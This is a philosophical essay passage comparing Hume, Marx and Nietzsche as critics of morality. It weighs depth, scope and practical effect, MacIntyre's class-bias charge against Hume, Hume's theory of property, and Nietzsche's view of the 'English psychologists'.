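In 1844 Marx wrote that to be radical is to grasp things by the root, and that for human beings the root is the human being. Hume fits this definition well. He thought it probable that our final verdict on a character depends on a feeling "which nature has made universal in the whole species", and he called the science of human nature the foundation of the other sciences.

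Marx soon came to think that a critique should not stop at human nature. In his 1845 notes on Feuerbach, he wrote that the human essence is really the ensemble of social relations, and that Feuerbach had failed to see that religious feeling is itself a social product. He could say the same about moral feeling. A landowner and a serf may both be born able to disapprove, but they grow up disapproving of different things, and Marx would explain the difference by how each of them lives.

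Hume can reply, as he did to Mandeville, that nobody could have taught morality to people who had no moral feelings to start with. This is a good reply about the capacity for disapproval, but it does not explain why the landowner disapproves of poachers and the serf does not.

The argument from human nature also rests on a confusion between the feeling of disapproval and a mistake about that feeling. Hume thought no revolution could stop people from feeling disapproval. But the mistake, if there is one, is to take this feeling for a quality of the act, and people may be able to stop doing that. Most participants in Pölzler and Wright's survey already rejected objective moral truths. Even if cruelty still strikes them as wrong in itself, they are not badly deceived, because they do not believe that appearance.

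Even if the mistake were incurable, discovering it would not obviously be more radical. A doctor who tells villagers that everyone dies describes a more permanent problem than one who tells them their well is poisoned, but the news about the well gives them something to do. Someone who admires Hume for finding a permanent fault is judging radicalism by depth, and may have to accept that the fault has less practical effect because it is permanent.

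### What each of them would change

In the *Manifesto*, Marx and Engels call the communist revolution the most radical break with traditional forms of property, and they expect an equally radical break with traditional ideas. Hume's theory gives some support to this expectation. In the second *Enquiry*, he imagines a world where nature supplies everyone with whatever they want, without any work. He says nobody there would ever have dreamed of "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice", because dividing up goods that never run out would be pointless. He thinks justice would be equally useless if everybody cared as much about other people's interests as about their own.

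Hume regarded a world of plenty as a poets' fiction, whereas Marx hoped that something like it would come about in the later phase of communism. If Marx was right about the future, Hume's theory also implies that people will outgrow the rules of property, but not that they will outgrow morality, since Hume expected kindness and the other social virtues to flourish in such a world.

Leiter's *Morality Critics* calls Nietzsche a direct critic of morality and Marx an indirect one. Nietzsche objects to what moral beliefs do to the people who hold them. He wants some people to stop believing that morality is good for them, which does not require a new economy. Marx objects mainly to capitalism, and to moral beliefs because they help to keep it going.

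Hume usually explained morality without attacking it, as Peter Kail points out in an article comparing him with Nietzsche. *Hume e Nietzsche sobre o naturalismo moral*, by Ribeiro, sets out Kail's argument. Both philosophers explain moral beliefs by natural causes, but Hume's target was a rival explanation, such as one that appealed to something beyond human nature, rather than morality itself. Nietzsche's account of the slave revolt casts doubt on morality because it gives moral beliefs a source that nobody would trust.

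Kail finds a closer parallel to the *Genealogy* in Hume's writing on religion. Someone who learns that belief in gods began in fear needs another reason to go on believing. Westphal adds that Hume asked what religious beliefs permit people to do. Hume observed that superstition can authorise any practice, "however barbarous or corrupted", and that people have committed terrible crimes while remaining devout. So he knew how to expose a belief by its motives and effects, but mostly chose not to do this to morality. This is strong evidence against calling him the more radical critic of morality, at least by intention.

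Ribeiro thinks readers underestimate how much Hume wanted to change people. He draws on John Immerwahr, who argues that the *Treatise* describes the calm passions and that Hume wrote his *Essays* to produce them. Hume used eloquence and historical examples to put readers in the position of spectators judging someone's character, since practice makes a passion stronger. On this view he was offering a kind of therapy, as Nietzsche did. But Hume wanted to strengthen an ability he thought nearly everyone already had, and hoped this would make people happier and governments steadier. Nietzsche wanted to provoke a few readers into disgust with their own moral beliefs.

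Nietzsche's ambitions were also limited. Leiter says on Elucidations that Nietzsche did not want everyone to give up the morality he attacked, and was content to leave it to "the herd". Even if he had succeeded completely, most people might have gone on living much as before.

### Depth, scope and practical effect compared

The table applies the three measures to each critic. For Hume, the answers about depth and scope depend on how one reads him.

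| | Hume | Marx | Nietzsche |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth** | *Depends on the reading.* Moral judgements are false (Mackie), could never have been true (Vogelmann), or are often true (Pigden, Shaw, Cohon) | Many moral ideas serve a class and hide this from the people who hold them | Moral judgements describe nothing real (Hassan), and the morality he attacks harms exceptional people |
| **Scope** | *Depends on the reading.* Every moral judgement if projection is a mistake; otherwise mainly partial judgements and praise of the monkish virtues | Ideas of right and justice that belong to class societies, but perhaps not his own ideal of emancipation | Every moral judgement, when he denies moral facts; Christian morality and its heirs, when he attacks morality's worth |
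| **Practical effect** | Small on every reading: people would stop admiring fasting and penance, and keep most other virtues | Very large if his predictions are right: an end to wage labour and to most of the need for rules of justice | Large for a few people, and small for everyone else |

Hume clearly finds a deeper fault in moral judgements than Nietzsche does only on Vogelmann's reading, since a judgement that could never have been true seems worse than one that happens to be false. The faults found by Mackie's Hume and Hassan's Nietzsche are about equally deep. Marx is harder to place, because he does not need to say whether moral facts exist, and some of the beliefs he attacks could be true by the standards of their own society. If being false is always a worse fault in a belief than being a useful disguise, Mackie's Hume goes deeper than Marx, but a worker who has lived by such a disguise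 might think it the worse fault.

Hume's critique is at most as broad in scope as Nietzsche's, and it is the narrowest of the three on readings that allow ordinary moral judgements to be true. It does not have the greatest practical effect on any reading. Marx's does if we count the effects he expected, but those expectations depend on claims about wages and abundance that many people now reject.

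### Whose feelings Hume describes

Hume may also have overlooked a class bias that Marx would have noticed. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that what Hume took for universal human nature was the outlook of the ruling elite in Hanoverian Britain. Erkan Balci's *Two Different Perspectives of MacIntyre on Hume* traces part of this criticism to the beginning of the second *Enquiry*. Hume says there that a philosopher who wants to list the virtues need only ask himself which qualities he would like other people to ascribe to him. Hume thinks the philosopher can hardly go wrong, because people's feelings on the subject are so alike.

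MacIntyre asks who these people are. He says that Hume's moral philosophy presupposes loyalty to a particular kind of society as much as Aristotle's does, but that Hume's loyalty is "of a highly ideological kind". Presumably he means that Hume thought he was describing everybody, whereas Aristotle had the citizens of a Greek city in mind. The guests in Hume's example admire Cleanthes for his industry and conversation, which an Edinburgh lawyer would value in a son-in-law, but a poor farmer might care more about whether Cleanthes would share his grain in a bad winter.

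Hume can answer that sharing grain is useful to others, so it was already on his list of virtues. He considered the general objection in "A Dialogue", which he published with the second *Enquiry*. The Rhine and the Rhône rise in the same mountains and the same gravity moves them, he says, but one flows north and the other south because the ground slopes differently. In the same way, the Greeks and the French admired different people because they lived in different circumstances, though both admired what they found useful or agreeable.

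This is a good reply to the charge that Hume was unaware of other ways of life. It also makes his theory less informative, because people's circumstances now explain why their moralities differ. Marx would ask who shaped those circumstances and who benefits from them.

Bernard Williams complains in *Whose justice?*, his London Review of Books review of MacIntyre's next book, that it casts more aspersions on Hume than Hume deserves. MacIntyre was later more generous to Hume's successors, as Kraut explains in a review of MacIntyre's 2016 book, *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*. In that book MacIntyre uses Marx to criticise the impersonal demands of modern morality, which he thinks mystify people who live under capitalism. He regards expressivism, the successor to the emotivism he had attacked in *After Virtue*, as a healthy reaction to those demands, and would prefer it to modern morality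 if those were the only two options. He thinks there is a third, because human beings can flourish or fail to flourish just as wolves can. A follower of Hume will reply that people who agree about when a wolf is flourishing may still disagree about whether a hermit is.

### Who gains from the rules of property

A Marxist has an easier target in Hume's theory of property. Hume argues that everyone must find himself "a gainer on balancing the account", because without justice society would dissolve and leave people in a savage and solitary condition. But factory workers are not choosing between their present wages and life outside society. They might be better off under different rules, which Hume's comparison does not rule out.

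The rules are also convenient for people who already own things. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume's first rule lets each person keep what he happens to have. After that, people can acquire property by being the first to take it, possessing it for a long time, owning what produced it (as a farmer owns his cow's calf), or inheriting it. They can also transfer it by consent. None of these rules depends on how much anyone needs. Hume thought that people would never agree about who needed or deserved more, so a rule based on need or merit would only start quarrels.

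Under a rule that everyone keeps what he has, a man with no land when the rule takes effect has agreed to respect everybody else's. Marx describes in *Capital* how some people became landless. Between 1814 and 1820, he says, the Duchess of Sutherland cleared about 15,000 people from her estate in the Scottish Highlands and turned their fields into pasture for sheep. If the rule takes effect after that, it protects the result of the clearance.

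In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), Hume wrote that the ownership of any house or piece of land, if traced back far enough, began in "fraud and injustice". He defended existing property anyway, because he thought reopening old claims would do more harm than leaving them alone. He also thought inequality was harmful. In the second *Enquiry* he says that it takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich, and in "Of Commerce" (1752) that everyone should, if possible, enjoy the fruits of his labour.

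Hume opposed sharing property out equally partly because some people are more skilful and hardworking than others, so possessions would soon become unequal again, and only a tyrannical government could prevent it. A Marxist will say that the factory owner grew rich by owning the factory, not by working harder than his spinners. If so, one of Hume's reasons for tolerating inequality does not apply to the owner. But a Marxist who objects in this way is using Hume's own test of whether people gain from the rules they live under. One can give up Hume's confidence in the property system of eighteenth-century Britain and still keep his theory.

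On one subject Hume came close to a theory of ideology himself. He asks in the *Treatise* why people condemn unfaithful women so much more severely than unfaithful men. His answer goes as follows:

1. Men will work to support children only if they believe the children are their own.
2. A man cannot easily be sure of this, so society has a use for strict rules about women's conduct.
3. People with an interest in women's fidelity disapprove of infidelity, and those with no interest are "carried along with the stream".
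4. Girls learn the rule so early that it feels natural to them.
5. People then apply it even to women who are too old to have children, where it no longer serves its original purpose.

Marx might have written most of this. But Hume thinks the rule benefits society, and he does not ask whether women would have chosen it.

Noorloos shows in *Hume on Structural Prejudices (Including His Own)* that Hume also had a theory of prejudice. He thought that people take over many opinions from custom, education or misplaced authority without thinking them through, and he paid more attention than earlier philosophers to the social side of prejudice. Yet in a footnote to his essay "Of National Characters", Hume wrote that he suspected Black people of being naturally inferior to white people. The footnote is awkward for his advice to find the virtues by looking into ourselves, because we may find our neighbours'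 prejudices there too. A follower of Hume can condemn the footnote by Hume's own standard, since Hume plainly had not corrected for his position, but his failure also means that taking up the general point of view is harder than he made it sound.

### Nietzsche on the English

Nietzsche was ruder about Hume than MacIntyre was. In section 252 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he says that the English are not a philosophical race, and that Hobbes, Hume and Locke lowered the value of the idea of a philosopher for more than a century. He insults them more than he argues against them, and he treats Hume, who was Scottish, as English.

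At the beginning of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche discusses unnamed "English psychologists" who, he says, explain morality by something passive in the mind, such as habit or forgetfulness. Hoy explains in *Nietzsche, Hume, and the genealogical method* that Nietzsche was reacting to a German, Paul Rée, whose account he called a perverse hypothesis of "the genuinely English type".

Nietzsche's complaint that people could not have forgotten why they first praised unselfishness does not affect Hume, who thought that usefulness still pleases us through sympathy whenever we notice it. Nietzsche's other objection comes closer to applying to Hume. He says that the word "good" came from nobles who used it of themselves, not from people who received kindness. Hume's spectator approves of a character mostly by sharing the feelings of the people it benefits, so to Nietzsche, Hume's account would seem to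 start with the wrong group.

Craig Beam's article *Hume and Nietzsche* (1996) gives Hume some support here. According to Ribeiro, Beam points out that Hume also admired people who were neither useful nor amiable. Hume says that a military hero may do society great harm, but that we still cannot refuse him our admiration, because merely contemplating such a character lifts the mind. Hume also regarded well-founded pride as a virtue. Beam thinks Hume rejected the monkish virtues partly because they crush pride and greatness of mind, which is very close to Nietzsche's objection to Christianity.

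Beam also argues that Hume and Nietzsche disagree less about kindness than they seem to. The pity Nietzsche attacked was Schopenhauer's, which means suffering with others and excludes any concern for oneself. Hume's benevolence is pleasant to the person who has it, and both philosophers expected happy people to be kinder than guilty ones. Beam thinks the main thing Hume lacks is a theory of how envy could create values. Hume describes envy and malice in detail, but treats them as reactions to other people's good fortune and never suggests that they might have produced a morality.

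Ribeiro replies that Beam has overlooked the main difference between Hume and Nietzsche. Hume thinks we sympathise with others because they resemble us, so his theory requires human beings to be alike. Nietzsche's belief in different types of people contradicts this. Even with a better account of envy, Hume could not have explained the slave revolt, because his theory has no higher type of person for the slaves to overthrow.

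This is a more serious objection than anything Nietzsche says about the English, but people who differ a great deal can still sympathise with one another, as when a general understands what hunger does to a clerk. Nietzsche's exceptional man could still decline to take up the general point of view, because he does not want other people's agreement. He would then have a taste that others do not share, which is roughly what Leiter thinks Nietzsche himself had.

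Hume and Nietzsche are closest in method. Leiter calls both of them speculative naturalists because they tried to explain human beings as a scientist would, before there was an established science of psychology to rely on. In the Elucidations interview, he says that both take beliefs they think reason cannot justify, such as the belief in causes for Hume or in morality for Nietzsche, and ask what it is about human beings that makes them hold those beliefs. Kail argues that they also agree that human beings differ from other animals only in degree. Swanton (2015) compares the two at book length in *The Virtue Ethics of Hume and Nietzsche*, reading both as philosophers of virtue for whom value depends on how people respond to things. Kail and Paolo Stellino are the editors of a volume on the pair for Oxford University Press.

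Hume and Nietzsche differ most in temperament. According to Russell, Bernard Williams sided with Nietzsche in rejecting the hope that human beings are "in harmony with their world", and thought Greek tragedy was more truthful. Hume tended to assume that virtue and happiness go together, although his example of the good man in a dungeon is an exception.
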